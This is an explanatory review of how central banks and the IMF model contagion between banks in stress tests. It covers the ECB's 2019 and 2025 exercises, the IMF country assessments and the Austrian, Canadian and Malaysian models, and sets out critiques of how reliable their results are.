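Suppose bank A has 2.5 of capital above the distress threshold. Bank B, which is in distress, owes A 5, and A loses 40% of that, or 2. B had also lent A 10 and wants the money back. A has 6 in spare cash, so it must raise another 4 by selling assets. At a 20% discount, it has to sell assets worth 5 and loses 1. The two losses total 3, which pushes A into distress, although it would have survived either one alone. If A had only 4 of assets to sell, it would also run out of cash.

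In this formula, the discount causes losses for the seller but not for other banks that hold the same securities. The model therefore captures the cost of raising cash but not how fire sales spread losses.

The threshold for distress matters more. A bank counts as distressed when its capital no longer covers its minimum requirement, its buffers and the extra cushion that supervisors recommend, called guidance. Before the credit crunch is added, about half of the 91 banks miss this combined target by the end of 2020. But *A bird's-eye view of the resilience of the European banking system* (Budnik, 2019) reports that fewer than 10% of them, with 2.8% of total assets, would have problems meeting the minimum requirements. The paper also notes that missing the full target would not necessarily trigger regulatory measures. In the contagion model, banks that miss it default on their debts, although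 most real banks in that position would still be paying them. The model's estimates therefore look more like an upper limit than a forecast.

The size of the effect is also unclear. The paper's summary gives 75 basis points by the end of 2020, but its section on contagion gives an average of 175 basis points across all quarters, with the combined ratio at 8.8% at the end. Budnik and colleagues do not reconcile these figures or divide the effect between credit losses, withdrawn funding and fire sales. Smaller euro area banks, which were not in the stress test but appear in the exposure data, lose 130 basis points on average. In the baseline scenario, no bank gets into distress and there is no contagion. The researchers calculate contagion afresh for each quarter, and its losses never feed back into the economy.

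A separate exercise modeled fire sales by banks and investment funds that hold the same kinds of assets. It assumed that banks sold assets after a loss to restore their ratio of assets to capital, and that funds sold assets to repay investors who withdrew after poor returns. Most of the funds' losses came from the scenario's initial fall in prices. Banks sold much more than funds did, though the funds' share of sales had been growing.

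#### Checking the model against the banks' own plans

Since 2014, the authorities have also used a questionnaire to ask banks how they would respond to the scenario without the test's constraints. In 2018, 18 of the largest banks, which together held 71% of the 91 banks' assets, answered it. Budnik and colleagues compared the answers with their model.

Both agree on the direction of the response. Banks cut lending to companies more than to households, and lending abroad more than at home, and they end up with higher capital ratios than in the constant-balance-sheet test. They disagree about profits:

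| Combined result for 18 banks over three years of the adverse scenario | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| Banks' own answers | profit of about €25 billion |
| Constant-balance-sheet test | loss of about €65 billion |
| Model with banks reacting | loss of more than €120 billion |

The banks also expected to raise new capital in the middle of the crisis and to pay out about 40% of their profits as dividends. As in the tests that Jenkinson had criticised in 2007, no bank could fully allow for the others' reactions. The agreement is some evidence that the model gets the banks' lending decisions roughly right, but it doesn't support the contagion estimate, because the comparison doesn't cover losses on loans between banks.

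### Adding investment funds and insurers

*Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues, 2025) used a newer tool called Interconnected System-wide stress test Analytics (ISA). It follows 2024 papers by co-author Sydow and others on how banks and investment funds amplify shocks and how insurers can soften them.

ISA's data cover the positions of 96 banks and 21,000 open-ended investment funds, which must repay investors who want to leave, at the end of 2024. The analysis concentrates on the nearly 8,000 funds based in the EU. Insurers appear only as national totals. The data include loans, securities and the fund shares that these firms hold in one another, and total assets come to €92 trillion.

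Funds are much more exposed to falling markets than banks are. Holdings whose value depends on bond and share prices make up 81% of the funds' assets, 36% of the insurers' and 15% of the banks'. About three-quarters of the banks' assets are exposed to credit risk, mainly through loans.

#### The order of events

1. The scenario's fall in prices hits every firm at once. Staff revalue all securities and fund shares. For banks, they add a quarter of the other losses, such as bad loans, that the official test projected for its first year.
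2. Investors withdraw money from funds that have done badly. Insurers recalculate what they owe customers, and some of the losses pass to policyholders whose contracts include a share of the profits.
3. Firms absorb losses on claims on any firm that defaulted in the previous round.
4. Firms with spare cash lend to those that are short.
5. Firms that are still short redeem fund shares or sell securities.
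6. A statistical model estimates how far the combined sales lower prices, which reduces the value of everyone's remaining holdings.
7. Staff check for new defaults. A bank defaults if its CET1 ratio drops below 4.5%, and a firm also fails if its liquid assets cannot cover the money flowing out.

Steps 3 to 7 repeat until the additional losses are close to zero. When an investor redeems a fund share to raise cash, the fund has to find that cash, possibly by selling securities. Funds also hold shares in other funds, so a loss can pass between them several times.

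#### What the 2025 test found

The first round lowered the banks' average CET1 ratio by 239 basis points in one quarter. Contagion lowered it by another 29 basis points, or 12% of the first-round fall. Those 29 basis points would be a smaller share of the official result, a fall of 4 percentage points over three years to 12.0%, according to the ECB's *Stress test shows that euro area banking sector is resilient* (2025). But ISA doesn't estimate what contagion would add over three years.

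Investment funds lost the most, relative to their holdings, in both rounds. Equity funds did worst because share prices fell furthest in the scenario, with euro area share indices down 52%. Investors pulled money out, the funds sold shares to repay them, and prices fell further. Insurers lost money on both their fund shares and their own securities, though lower liabilities offset part of this. Banks lost less. Among them, the largest international banks and universal banks, which combine lending with business in financial markets, had the largest second-round losses, while custodians, which mostly look after other people's assets, had the smallest.

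The main channel was fire sales by funds, which reduced the value of securities and fund shares that banks also owned. In the 2019 exercise, banks did most of the selling. The rules for bank sales probably explain much of this difference. Banks in 2019 sold assets to restore a target ratio, so a small loss could lead to large sales, whereas in ISA they sell only when they need cash.

Defaults probably contributed little to the 29 basis points. The banks' average CET1 ratio started at about 16% and was still more than 13% after both rounds, far above ISA's 4.5% failure threshold. Under the 2019 threshold, some of the weaker banks might already have been in distress.

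#### What the 29 basis points depend on

The most important assumption about funds concerns how they raise cash to repay investors. Grassi and colleagues assume that funds draw on their own cash only to a limited extent and never charge exit fees or suspend withdrawals. They acknowledge that, in practice, exit fees, suspensions and greater use of cash could reduce the losses. The estimate may therefore be too high.

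The result for banks also depends on hedges, which are positions that gain value when other positions lose it. Staff set each bank's hedge ratio so that ISA's first-round market losses matched those in the official test. On average, banks had hedged around 20% of their market risk, but about a third of them had negative ratios, meaning that their extra positions increased their losses when prices fell. If hedge ratios were 10 percentage points lower, the banks' CET1 ratio would fall by another 40 basis points on average, which is more than the contagion effect. Banks can change their hedges within days, so the end-2024 figures might be out of date by the time of a crisis.

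The quarterly horizon leaves out damage that takes longer, including the credit crunch in the 2019 model. To avoid an overlap with ISA's own calculations, staff also removed the losses that the official test includes from the default of each bank's three largest counterparties. (A counterparty is the firm on the other side of a trade or loan.)

ISA starts from one scenario that hits every firm at the same time. The ECB's reverse stress test of geopolitical risk instead used a separate scenario for each of 110 banks. According to ABBL, which represents banks in Luxembourg, each bank worked backwards from a fall of at least 300 basis points in its CET1 ratio to a scenario that could cause it. This may reveal dangers that a common scenario misses, but 110 separate scenarios cannot simply be used in step 1.

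### Clearing houses and simultaneous failures

The network also leaves out central counterparties, or clearing houses, through which euro area banks route 79% of their derivatives and securities financing by face value. Baena and Molitor estimated their effect separately in a box alongside the ISA results. If a member of a clearing house fails and its collateral doesn't cover the losses, the clearing house uses some of its own money and then a default fund to which all members contribute. In 2018, the default of a single trader, Einar Aas, used up two-thirds of Nasdaq Clearing's default fund.

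Baena and Molitor started from a test of clearing houses by the European Securities and Markets Authority and tripled its losses to match the harsher bank scenario. Default funds lost €13.7 billion. The clearing houses covered about €0.5 billion of this, and their members covered the rest. This lowered the banks' CET1 ratios by 9.7 basis points on average, and by more at the few large banks that dominate clearing. The calculation excludes the cash squeeze from margin calls, which may do more harm than the losses.

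In a second box, Baena and Grassi looked at what happens when counterparties fail at the same time. The official method treats their defaults as independent. Fifteen large banks had reported their biggest counterparties in ten sectors, 634 firms in all, and 10% of these firms had links to more than three of the banks. The researchers simulated the firms' asset values 100,000 times, preserving the correlations between them.

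Compared with independent defaults, average losses hardly changed, but losses at the 95th percentile nearly doubled. They rose much further with correlations from 2020 and higher default probabilities. In the most severe tenth of simulations, investment funds accounted for 72% of the losses, partly because five of the survey's categories were types of fund. The simulation only assumes that firms whose values fell together between 2019 and 2024 are likely to fail together, without tracing how one failure causes another.

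## How do the IMF and other central banks analyse contagion?

IMF staff usually start with a simple simulation in which one bank, or one country's whole banking system, stops paying its debts. They then calculate the losses to its lenders and borrowers. In several recent country assessments, the simulation showed little danger of one domestic bank bringing down others. Cross-border effects were larger and depended more on the assumptions. Central banks in Austria, Canada and Malaysia have built their own models, which add market losses, fire sales or firms other than banks.

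### One failure, two kinds of loss

The IMF's method comes from Espinosa-Vega and Solé (2010), in *Cross-Border Financial Surveillance*. A failed bank hurts the others in two ways. Its lenders lose their money, which is a credit shock, and its borrowers have to find funding elsewhere, which is a funding shock. Another bank fails in turn if

λ × claims on failed banks + δ × ρ × borrowing from failed banks > capital

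Here λ is the loss given default, ρ is the share of the lost funding that the bank cannot replace, and δ is the bank's loss on each 1 of cash it raises by selling assets. If prices have halved, a bank must sell assets it bought for 2 to raise 1, so δ is 1. The modeller then runs the usual loop until no more banks fail.

Suppose Bank A has capital of 5, has lent 3 to one failed bank and has borrowed 6 from another. It recovers nothing on its loan, so it loses 3. It replaces 65% of the lost funding and raises the remaining 2.1 by selling assets at half price, which loses it another 2.1. Its total loss of 5.1 exceeds its capital, so it fails.

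The ECB's 2019 model used almost the same arithmetic. Its discount ÷ (1 − discount) is equivalent to δ, but the model accounted for each bank's spare cash, while Espinosa-Vega and Solé gave every bank the same ρ. Their method also assumes that a borrower must repay a failed lender immediately, regardless of when the loan was due, but it lets only failed banks withdraw funding. Northern Rock's lenders had not failed when they stopped lending to it, so this funding shock would not have reproduced that crisis.

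### What happens when a whole country's banks default?

Espinosa-Vega and Solé tried the method on 18 countries, treating each country's banking system as a single bank. They took the claims from the Bank for International Settlements' (BIS) statistics for the end of 2007. They assumed that creditors recover nothing at first, that banks replace 65% of lost funding and that assets sell at half their book value. They then simulated each country's banks defaulting in turn on everything they owed to foreign banks, a scenario they acknowledged was extreme.

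The table shows the six countries whose failure does the most damage and how many of the other 17 systems fail as a result.

| First system to fail | Credit shock | Credit and funding shocks | Credit shock, by final debtor | Both shocks, by final debtor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 17 | 10 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| Italy | 7 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 14 | 0 | 13 |
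| Germany | 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Spain | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

With only the credit shock, Italy's default brings down France, then Belgium, Germany and Switzerland, and finally Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands. When the funding shock is added, the same fifteen banking systems end up failing whichever of five European countries fails first, and the three survivors, Canada, Japan and the United States, each lose more than 70% of their capital. Espinosa-Vega and Solé suggest that many earlier studies found little contagion because they modelled only credit losses.

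The credit-only results already showed signs of this. Germany's failure caused no other failures, but it wiped out 96% of Sweden's capital and 87% of Switzerland's, so even a modest funding loss could make them fail too. The amount of capital lost is therefore more informative than the number of failures.

The last two columns use the same method but record differently who owes the money. If Deutsche Bank's London subsidiary lends to Santander's London subsidiary, the data behind the first two columns count this as a German loan to Britain, while the data behind the last two count it as a German loan to Spain if Santander's head office has guaranteed it. This change alone reduces the number of failures that Italy causes from 7 to 0, and under both shocks it leaves Germany causing almost no failures and Spain causing none.

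Neither set of figures is clearly better. Recording loans by location exaggerates the importance of Britain, where foreign banks have more business than British ones. Recording them by final debtor relies on guarantees that may be worthless once the guarantor has failed. The American and British results hold under both methods, so they are the most reliable part of the exercise. Espinosa-Vega and Solé presented all the numbers as illustrations of the method, not judgements on particular countries.

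#### Guarantees that move the risk elsewhere

A bank can pay another to cover its loss if a borrower defaults, through a guarantee or a credit derivative. Such contracts, which Espinosa-Vega and Solé call risk transfers, change who suffers when someone fails:

exposure to a borrower = loans to it + protection sold against its default − protection bought against its default

Suppose Bank A lends 10 to Bank B and buys a guarantee for 6 of it from Bank C. If B fails and repays nothing, A loses 4 and C loses 6, although C never lent B anything. If C has already failed, A loses the full 10. The simulation therefore cancels the guarantees a bank has issued as soon as that bank fails.

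The BIS figures showed how much risk banks in one country had passed to banks in another, but not whose default the contracts covered, so Espinosa-Vega and Solé tested two guesses. The first was that the guarantees covered borrowers in the same proportions as ordinary loans did. In that case, risk transfers made Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland safer. The second was that every guarantee given by Belgian and Swiss banks covered France, and every Dutch one covered Germany. In that case, France's failure brought down 11 other banking systems through credit losses alone, compared with none without risk transfers.

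Nobody had the data to tell which guess was more accurate. Guarantees can spread losses across many banks or concentrate them in a few, and a supervisor who knows only the totals can't tell which. The researchers saw this as a reason to collect better data.

### How the IMF uses the method in country assessments

In October 2010 the IMF's directors welcomed the mapping of links between financial systems as a first step towards "systemic risk maps", according to the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 10/150* (2010). A 2014 review of the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which the IMF had used for its 2011 test of British banks, called for deeper analysis of these links and a closer connection with stress tests.

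The guidance in *Interconnectedness and Contagion Analysis* (Bricco and Xu, 2019) divides the work into three phases. Staff map who is connected to whom, model how trouble could spread, and interpret the results alongside the stress tests to give advice. They build the map from supervisors' confidential data on loans between banks, national statistics on what each sector of the economy owes the others, and BIS figures for cross-border claims. The map alone can show where to look for contagion risks. In Spain in 2017, it showed that the five largest banks accounted for more than 85% of lending between banks, and that banks' dealings within their own groups were larger than their dealings with one another.

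In the modelling phase, staff usually apply the Espinosa-Vega and Solé method, or a variant of it, to data on exposures. Bricco and Xu recommend checking the results against market prices. One technique estimates how much of the movement in a bank's share price comes from shocks to other banks. Another, like the calculation in Haldane's 2009 speech, estimates how large losses become when some institutions are already in distress. Prices can reveal links that no exposure report contains, such as investors' belief that two banks have the same weaknesses. But share prices also move together when the same news affects every bank, and most of these techniques cannot identify where the trouble began.

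#### Luxembourg

The 2017 assessment of Luxembourg found little risk of contagion among sixteen domestic banks. Staff simulated the failure of each bank in turn, and no failure caused another. The most damaging failure cost the other banks an average of less than 0.4% of their capital. The most vulnerable bank lost an average of less than 1.2% of its capital across the other banks' failures.

This result was largely predictable from the map, because each bank's claims on the other fifteen totalled less than its capital. Even if all fifteen had failed and repaid nothing, losses on loans could not have wiped out the remaining bank's capital. When staff added insurers, which keep large deposits with banks, the banks generally posed more danger to the insurers than the insurers did to them.

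Luxembourg also has the world's second-largest investment fund industry, and the staff used market techniques to analyse it. They estimated each type of fund's probability of distress from how often its returns had fallen below a threshold over the past year. Bond funds and mixed funds had the strongest links to others. The funds had few links to Luxembourg's banks, but most of those banks are subsidiaries of foreign groups without traded shares, so the analysis covered only four that had issued bonds.

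#### The euro area and Indonesia

The results are not always so robust. For the 2018 assessment of the euro area, staff used a variant that Covi, Gorpe and Kok developed, with separate figures for each bank's failure threshold, funding and saleable assets. Within the euro area, only one bank became acutely distressed even under extreme assumptions. In the global network, the number of acutely distressed banks more than doubled when staff raised the loss given default from 60% to 80% and the share of funding that banks could not replace from 50% to 65%. Both sets of values are plausible in a crisis, so the global results are more useful as a range than as a single estimate.

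For Indonesia in 2017, IMF staff built the method into the stress test itself. After each year of the adverse scenario, staff assumed that any bank below the hurdle rate defaulted on its debts to other banks. They subtracted the resulting losses from the other banks' capital and started the next year with the reduced figures. Contagion losses could therefore weaken a bank before the next year's recession losses, whereas the ECB's 2019 model calculated contagion afresh each quarter.

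By the end of the scenario, contagion had lowered the Indonesian banks' capital ratio by about 0.5 percentage points. Bricco and Xu call this relatively low and attribute it to limited lending between banks. It is still more than the 0.29 percentage points in the ECB's 2025 test, probably in part because banks that miss a hurdle rate count as defaulting in the Indonesian test.

Bricco and Xu list other weaknesses. The modeller usually sets the parameters in advance, sometimes without regard to the stress test scenario. Like the ECB's 2019 model, the basic method ignores the effect of fire sales on other holders of the same assets.

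#### Spain

Spanish banks have large businesses abroad, so in 2017 IMF staff looked mainly at cross-border links. When they counted only claims between banks, failures in France, Britain and the United States did the most damage to Spanish banks. Brazil, Mexico, Turkey and Chile could also matter when staff counted all foreign claims.

A 2024 IMF technical note found that Spanish banks were not significantly vulnerable to trouble at foreign banks. That finding leaves out much of their foreign risk, because about 70% of their foreign claims in the 2017 assessment were on households, companies and other private borrowers outside banking. A deep recession in Mexico could cause them large losses without any Mexican bank failing. The 2024 note also found that the main Spanish banks could cope comfortably with falling market prices but would have cash-flow problems if ordinary depositors withdrew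 large amounts.

### Austria: banks that fail together

RAMSI drew on earlier work in Austria, where the central bank's Systemic Risk Monitor was based on research by Elsinger, Lehar and Summer. In *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (2006), they simulated random changes in markets and in borrowers' defaults, and calculated what each Austrian bank would have left. They then used the Eisenberg–Noe clearing calculation to settle the banks' debts to one another.

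This let them separate banks that failed because of their own losses from those that failed only because other banks hadn't paid them. Most of the danger came from banks with similar assets losing money at the same time. Contagion was rare, but when it happened it could destroy a large part of the banking system. These findings fit Upper's survey of such simulations.

### Canada: from one scenario to many

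The Bank of Canada's existing stress-testing tools work in sequence. A scenario drives models of defaults by households and companies, and those defaults determine the banks' losses. A contagion model then calculates further losses if banks default. *Understanding Systemic Risks in the Canadian Financial System* (Bruneau, Clazie-Thomson and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper, argues that this sequence cannot show how a moderate shock grows into a crisis, because it includes no feedback from the banks to asset prices and the economy. The tools also leave out most non-bank firms, which hold more than 60% of the financial assets in the Canadian system.

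Their paper brings together several newer models. One, by Hałaj and Hipp, divides past changes in Canadian banks' capital ratios into the original shocks and the contagion that followed. In the 2008 crisis, contagion multiplied the shocks by 2.4. Loans and other contracts between institutions added a fairly steady 40% or so until 2020. Lost confidence and falling asset prices caused the sharp rises in contagion, both in 2008 and when a mortgage lender, Home Trust, got into trouble in 2017.

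The ECB's 2025 test found that contagion added only 12% to first-round losses. The Canadian estimate captures lost confidence through share prices, which may explain some of the gap. It also treats good and bad news alike, so the 2.4 describes how strongly capital ratios moved, not how much the banks would lose in the next crisis.

Two other models simulate future trouble:

- An agent-based model, in which banks, life insurers, pension funds and investment funds each follow fixed rules. Investment funds make shocks worse by selling when their investors leave, while pension funds soften them by buying cheap assets. The model doesn't require anyone to buy what a distressed firm sells.
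- A model of the six largest banks, in which each chooses the loans and securities that bring the best return for its shareholders, allowing for what the other five will do. A bank can sell an asset only if another bank buys it, so the price depends on how much the others can absorb.

Staff ran the model of the six banks on 1,000 scenarios starting in mid-2020, when the minimum CET1 ratio was 9%. Total lending held fairly steady as long as the weakest bank's ratio stayed above about 9.5%, but it declined much faster below that, so borrowers were harmed before any bank had breached the minimum. Outcomes also varied more below that level, because healthy banks took over some of the lending that weak ones gave up.

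The same model can run a reverse stress test. Staff simulate many two-year paths for the economy, pick out those that leave the banks with dangerously low capital, and identify the shocks that caused them. In the ECB's reverse test, each bank looked for its own scenario that would reduce its capital by a fixed amount. The Canadian version applies each scenario to all six banks at once, so the banks' reactions to one another affect which scenarios are dangerous.

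Bruneau and colleagues want a system-wide toolkit that combines strategic reactions, non-bank firms, and cash shortages that develop within days. Their existing agent-based model includes non-bank firms but has them follow fixed rules, while their strategic model covers only banks. The paper is staff research and does not set out Bank of Canada policy.

### Malaysia: a shock from abroad

The concern in Malaysia was banks' external debt, which had almost tripled since 2008, to 23.4% of national output at the end of 2017. *Cross-border interbank contagion risk to the Malaysian banking system*, by two economists at the central bank (Sababathy and Lim, 2019), tests what would happen to 54 banks if foreign financial institutions defaulted on some of their debts and withdrew funding at the same time.

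The banks take losses on their foreign loans. To replace the lost funding, they draw on their deposits at the central bank and then sell liquid securities, a large share of which is Malaysian government debt. All their remaining securities also lose value, by an amount based on the worst historical move in government bond yields. Banks then write down their loans to weakened domestic banks in proportion to each borrower's loss of capital, as in DebtRank. Sababathy and Lim chose this rule because limits on single exposures make it hard for one default to cause another.

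The study used banks' reports of which domestic borrowers they had lent to, so it did not have to estimate that part of the exposure matrix. For foreign loans before 2017, it had only country totals. Contagion risk from foreign shocks fell significantly between 2013 and 2017, even though cross-border lending and borrowing grew. The share of possible links between banks and their counterparties that existed also fell, from 20.7% to 18.2%. This is weaker evidence of safety, since fewer links can carry larger loans. The systemically important banks remained the most likely to spread losses.

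DebtRank's proportional write-down is the weakest step. Sababathy and Lim assume that its overstated and understated losses roughly cancel out, but say that nobody can measure these errors rigorously. The direction of change since 2013 is probably more reliable than the size of the losses in either year.

Their study was part of a regional project on cross-border contagion. *Cross-border Interbank Contagion Risk Analysis* (Matousek, 2019) introduces it together with parallel chapters on India, Indonesia, South Korea, Papua New Guinea, the Philippines and Vietnam.

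## How far can the results of these modules be trusted?

Recent estimates of contagion are mostly small. The ECB's tool produced an estimate of 29 basis points in 2025, and in IMF staff's simulations of Luxembourg no bank's failure caused another. These results are reassuring only if the same models could have produced large estimates. On 19 August 2008 the IMF reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

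Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), then economists at the BIS, begin *Stress-testing macro stress testing* with the Icelandic verdict. They knew of no system-wide stress test before the crisis that had detected the danger. They conclude that such tests are bad at giving warnings in calm times but useful once a crisis has begun, when the weak points are visible and bankers are readier to listen. They also think researchers put too much effort into mapping who has lent to whom. They write that a crisis acts "like a tsunami that sweeps away all before it", rather than knocking banks over one by one like dominoes, because banks hold similar assets and investors run from all of them at once.

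Later reviewers saw more promise in the modelling. *Designing Effective Macroprudential Stress Tests* (Demekas, 2015) surveyed the models that central banks use and found real progress in capturing how banks react to a shock, but little in measuring whether the system as a whole could keep working. *Macroprudential Stress Tests and Policies* (Anderson, Danielsson and colleagues, 2018) compared the approaches of eight authorities. Most covered losses on loans between banks, but very few went far into fire sales or panic. Aymanns and colleagues reviewed mainly academic models and expected simulations to improve as central banks collected better data, though they accepted that nobody could yet model the financial system realistically. All three reviewed other people's work, and their evidence is firmer on the scenarios than on contagion.

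### No contagion until a bank fails

Many modules add no losses until a bank crosses a threshold, which is why RAMSI's loop never ran in the 2011 test. Anderson and colleagues illustrate the effect with a graph from Austrian research. As the scenario gets harsher, losses with and without contagion rise together until the losses with contagion jump. A supervisor may therefore see no contagion in one scenario, but in a slightly harsher one get losses so large that turning them directly into capital requirements would provoke a political backlash. The point where losses jump also shifts over time, since banks with plenty of spare capital can absorb a much bigger shock before contagion begins.

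Stress test scenarios are often too mild. *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) compared simple stress tests with 43 real banking crises in 30 countries. According to Demekas, only about half of these crises followed a weak economy, and in nearly 70% of cases a scenario based on past experience was milder than the actual events. Borio and colleagues add that, on average, output had not yet shrunk much when a crisis began, and credit was still growing. The standard scenario, in which a deep recession damages the banks, therefore often has the order of events wrong. An ordinary shock is enough to break a fragile system, so a model that shows a breakdown only after an extreme shock fails to capture that fragility.

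Surviving one shock doesn't show that a system would survive others that are equally likely, so Demekas recommends running many scenarios instead of one or two. Bank of Canada staff have since done this. Borio and colleagues suggest increasing the shock until the system breaks, and distrusting the model if the shock needed to break it looks unrealistically large.

Modellers can also remove the threshold, as DebtRank does, and there is evidence that a bank's troubles build up before it fails. Aymanns, Caceres and others, whose work Demekas cites, studied about 10,000 American banks over 21 years and 2,700 banks worldwide over ten. Banks paid more for funding as their capital fell, and the increase was steeper for weak banks and in bad times. But this finding is about the price of funding, whereas Northern Rock could hardly borrow at all.

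Anderson and colleagues also warn against treating a large contagion loss as the amount of extra capital banks need. Suppose Bank B fails in the test and Bank A loses 2 as a result. If the supervisor makes B raise enough capital to survive, A no longer loses the 2, so requiring A to hold capital against that loss as well would count it twice.

### Guesses that decide the outcome

Once contagion does start, its size depends on quantities that researchers have measured poorly, such as bankruptcy costs and price falls in fire sales. In the earlier example of three banks, a small rise in bankruptcy costs turned one failure into three. RAMSI's modellers had to set the price falls partly by judgement. Bank A, with capital of 5 and government bonds worth 20, loses 8% of its capital if forced sales lower bond prices by 2%, and 40% if prices fall by 10%.

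Borio and colleagues show that a cautious-looking loss estimate can be far too low. Before the crisis, testers had little default history for many asset-backed securities, which pay out from pools of loans such as mortgages, so they often treated them like corporate bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues repeated this procedure for February 2007 with a scenario meant to be severe. In each rating class, as many bonds defaulted as in the worst period on record, essentially the Great Depression, and the rest lost three times as much as in their worst year since 1990. The simulated losses were still much smaller than the real ones for every rating except the safest, AAA.

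The Swiss bank UBS, which needed state money to survive the crisis, had a worse problem with its own tests. It had hedged only part of its holdings of the supposedly safest slices of complex securities, but its models treated the hedged positions as risk-free. Borio and colleagues point out that UBS could have run the actual events of the crisis as its scenario and still detected no problem.

They also complain that stress tests generally give a single figure with no margin of error, although a model with many estimated equations must have a wide one. Modellers usually respond by rerunning the model with other values and reporting the range of results, as IMF staff did for the euro area. This helps when the modeller knows which numbers are uncertain, but not when the model has set an exposure to zero, as happened at UBS.

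### Banks that cannot change their minds

The banks in most of these models follow fixed rules, whereas real banks hoard cash and sell early because they fear what others will do. Modellers usually base the rules on past behaviour, which Demekas considers a serious handicap in a crisis, when old patterns break down and people adapt using poor information. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. People change their behaviour when a policy changes, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to the new policy's effects.

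Aymanns and colleagues accept that models with fixed rules typically fail this test, but defend them because researchers can check a rule against observed behaviour, which they cannot do with a bank's preferences. They add that the main alternative, working out the best strategy for each firm given everyone else's, is usually possible only in very simplified settings. The defence is strongest where a contract leaves little choice. A fund that gets a margin call has to find the cash whatever its managers expect, whereas a bank deciding whether to lend to a rival under strain has no such rule.

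The reviewers disagree about whether modelling behaviour more realistically would solve the problem. Demekas recommends agent-based models, in which firms can differ from one another and make mistakes. Anderson and colleagues like them in principle, but doubt that modellers can foresee all the important interactions or that the links between firms stay the same after a shock.

Modellers often leave out rescues on purpose. Demekas argues that a test which assumed a bailout, or let banks take every possible defensive measure, would hide the distress it is supposed to reveal. Leaving out rescues probably makes contagion look worse than it would be in practice, but the modules also leave out hoarding and early sales, which makes it look milder. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

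Banks can also learn to guess a test's scenario, and may then rearrange their portfolios to pass without becoming any safer. Demekas thinks using several models and many scenarios would limit this, but it would cost more and make the results harder to explain.

In 2023 the Bank of England asked firms what they would do instead of inventing rules for their behaviour. Borio and colleagues had doubted years earlier that this approach would work, because firms have reasons to misreport, their own models may be wrong, and it was hard to imagine a reliable way of turning rounds of answers into an outcome. The Bank's exercise partly supports these doubts, since clearing members badly overestimated the extra margin they would have to pay. But the Bank also found that funds were counting on loans that banks would refuse, and this finding depended more on firms stating their intentions honestly than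 on accurate numbers.

### Maps with missing pieces

An exposure matrix shows exposures on one past date. Demekas notes that weeks or months may pass between the data cutoff and the results, so authorities can hardly run such a test more than once or twice a year. Positions can change a lot within a year, as hedge funds' borrowing against gilts did after the Bank of England's 2023 exercise.

The data also have gaps where the danger may be greatest. Anderson and colleagues note that regulators collect exposures country by country, so researchers often cannot see both ends of a cross-border loan. Firms in trouble have the strongest reasons to hide their positions. Most network models include only unsecured loans between banks and leave out derivatives and banks' holdings of one another's securities. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate by Poledna and others that unsecured loans account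 for only about 10% of the systemic risk from direct links. If that share is typical, a module confined to those loans misses most of that risk, before counting fire sales or panic. Mexico's central bank has narrowed the gap by extending its records from interbank loans to securities, derivatives and foreign exchange.

Models based on market prices need far less data. They use share prices and the cost of insuring banks' debts to estimate how likely banks are to fail, separately or together. Demekas wants authorities to use them alongside balance-sheet models, partly because market-based models can easily include non-banks. The Bank of Israel could update one every day. Anderson and colleagues note that investors act on their beliefs about which banks depend on one another, even when the real exposures differ.

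Borio and colleagues found that price-based measures of risk were unusually low before the global financial crisis and showed trouble only when markets came under open stress in mid-2007. They call this the paradox of financial instability, in which the system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable. For early warnings, they prefer to check whether credit and property prices are both rising far above trend, a cruder signal that they consider fairly reliable a few years ahead. When this signal appears, they would make the stress scenarios harsher.

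### Too few crises to check the whole model

Researchers would ideally test a module by running it on balance sheets from before many crises and comparing its predictions with what followed, but systemic crises are rare and the data from them are poor. Each crisis also changes the system, because firms hedge against a repeat and regulators change the rules. Alfaro and Drehmann found that the statistical relationships in stress-testing models tend to break down. Borio and colleagues say more flexible equations don't solve this, because there are too few crises to estimate them from.

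Researchers therefore check the parts separately. They can compare an equation for mortgage defaults with decades of arrears, or a price-impact estimate with the effect of actual sales. The few checks on larger pieces have mostly left out contagion, including the comparisons of RAMSI and the ECB's 2019 model with the banks' own projections. Even if each part were accurate, the full model might not be. Farmer and colleagues found that much of the damage comes from the interaction between channels, the step with the least data behind it.

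Aymanns and colleagues are the most optimistic on this point. They thought the large datasets central banks were assembling might let researchers match a simulated system to the real one firm by firm, which nobody had done by 2018. Covi and Škrinjarić have since used such detailed records for British banks, but they had no default to test their model against.

Borio and colleagues defend stress tests because the exercises force economists, supervisors and loan officers to reconcile their separate views of risk, and to keep data they would otherwise have thrown away. These benefits don't make a contagion figure more accurate.

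### A safe system or a blind model?

If a module produces a small contagion figure, either losses would stop quickly or they would spread by a route the model leaves out. Anderson and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They cite Adrian and Shin, who pointed out that domino models need implausibly large shocks to produce much contagion, whereas the major American banks came close to failure in 2008 with relatively small exposures to subprime mortgages.

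The disagreement with Borio and colleagues is smaller than it sounds. One of their main pieces of evidence for the tsunami is the Austrian simulation by Elsinger, Lehar and Summer, which passed losses between banks only through unpaid debts. It is good evidence that domino effects on loans are weak, but it cannot rule out the other channels. Fire-sale modules also model shared assets. The tsunami argument therefore counts more against modules limited to loans than against ISA, where fire sales were the main channel.

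One way to choose between the two explanations is to run the same model on a period when contagion was severe. The study of loans between British banks did this and found a much higher figure for the crisis, so its low figure for later years is informative, at least for loans between banks. An ISA figure for 2007 would make the 29 basis points much easier to interpret.

Modellers can also add a missing channel and see how much the result changes. In a Bank of Canada model that Demekas describes, adding liquidity problems and losses between banks to credit losses lowered the banks' combined capital by a further 20%. The system is more likely to be safe if the figure barely changes as modellers add channels. If it changes a lot each time, the next missing channel may matter too. A module limited to interbank loans would have missed both the bond losses and the run that brought down Silicon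 Valley Bank in 2023.

Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to establish a result for one channel. The Luxembourg result holds for any loss given default and however the banks behave, because each bank had lent the others less than its own capital. But it does not cover a bank that a recession has already weakened.

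## What have supervisors done with the results, and how useful do they say they are?

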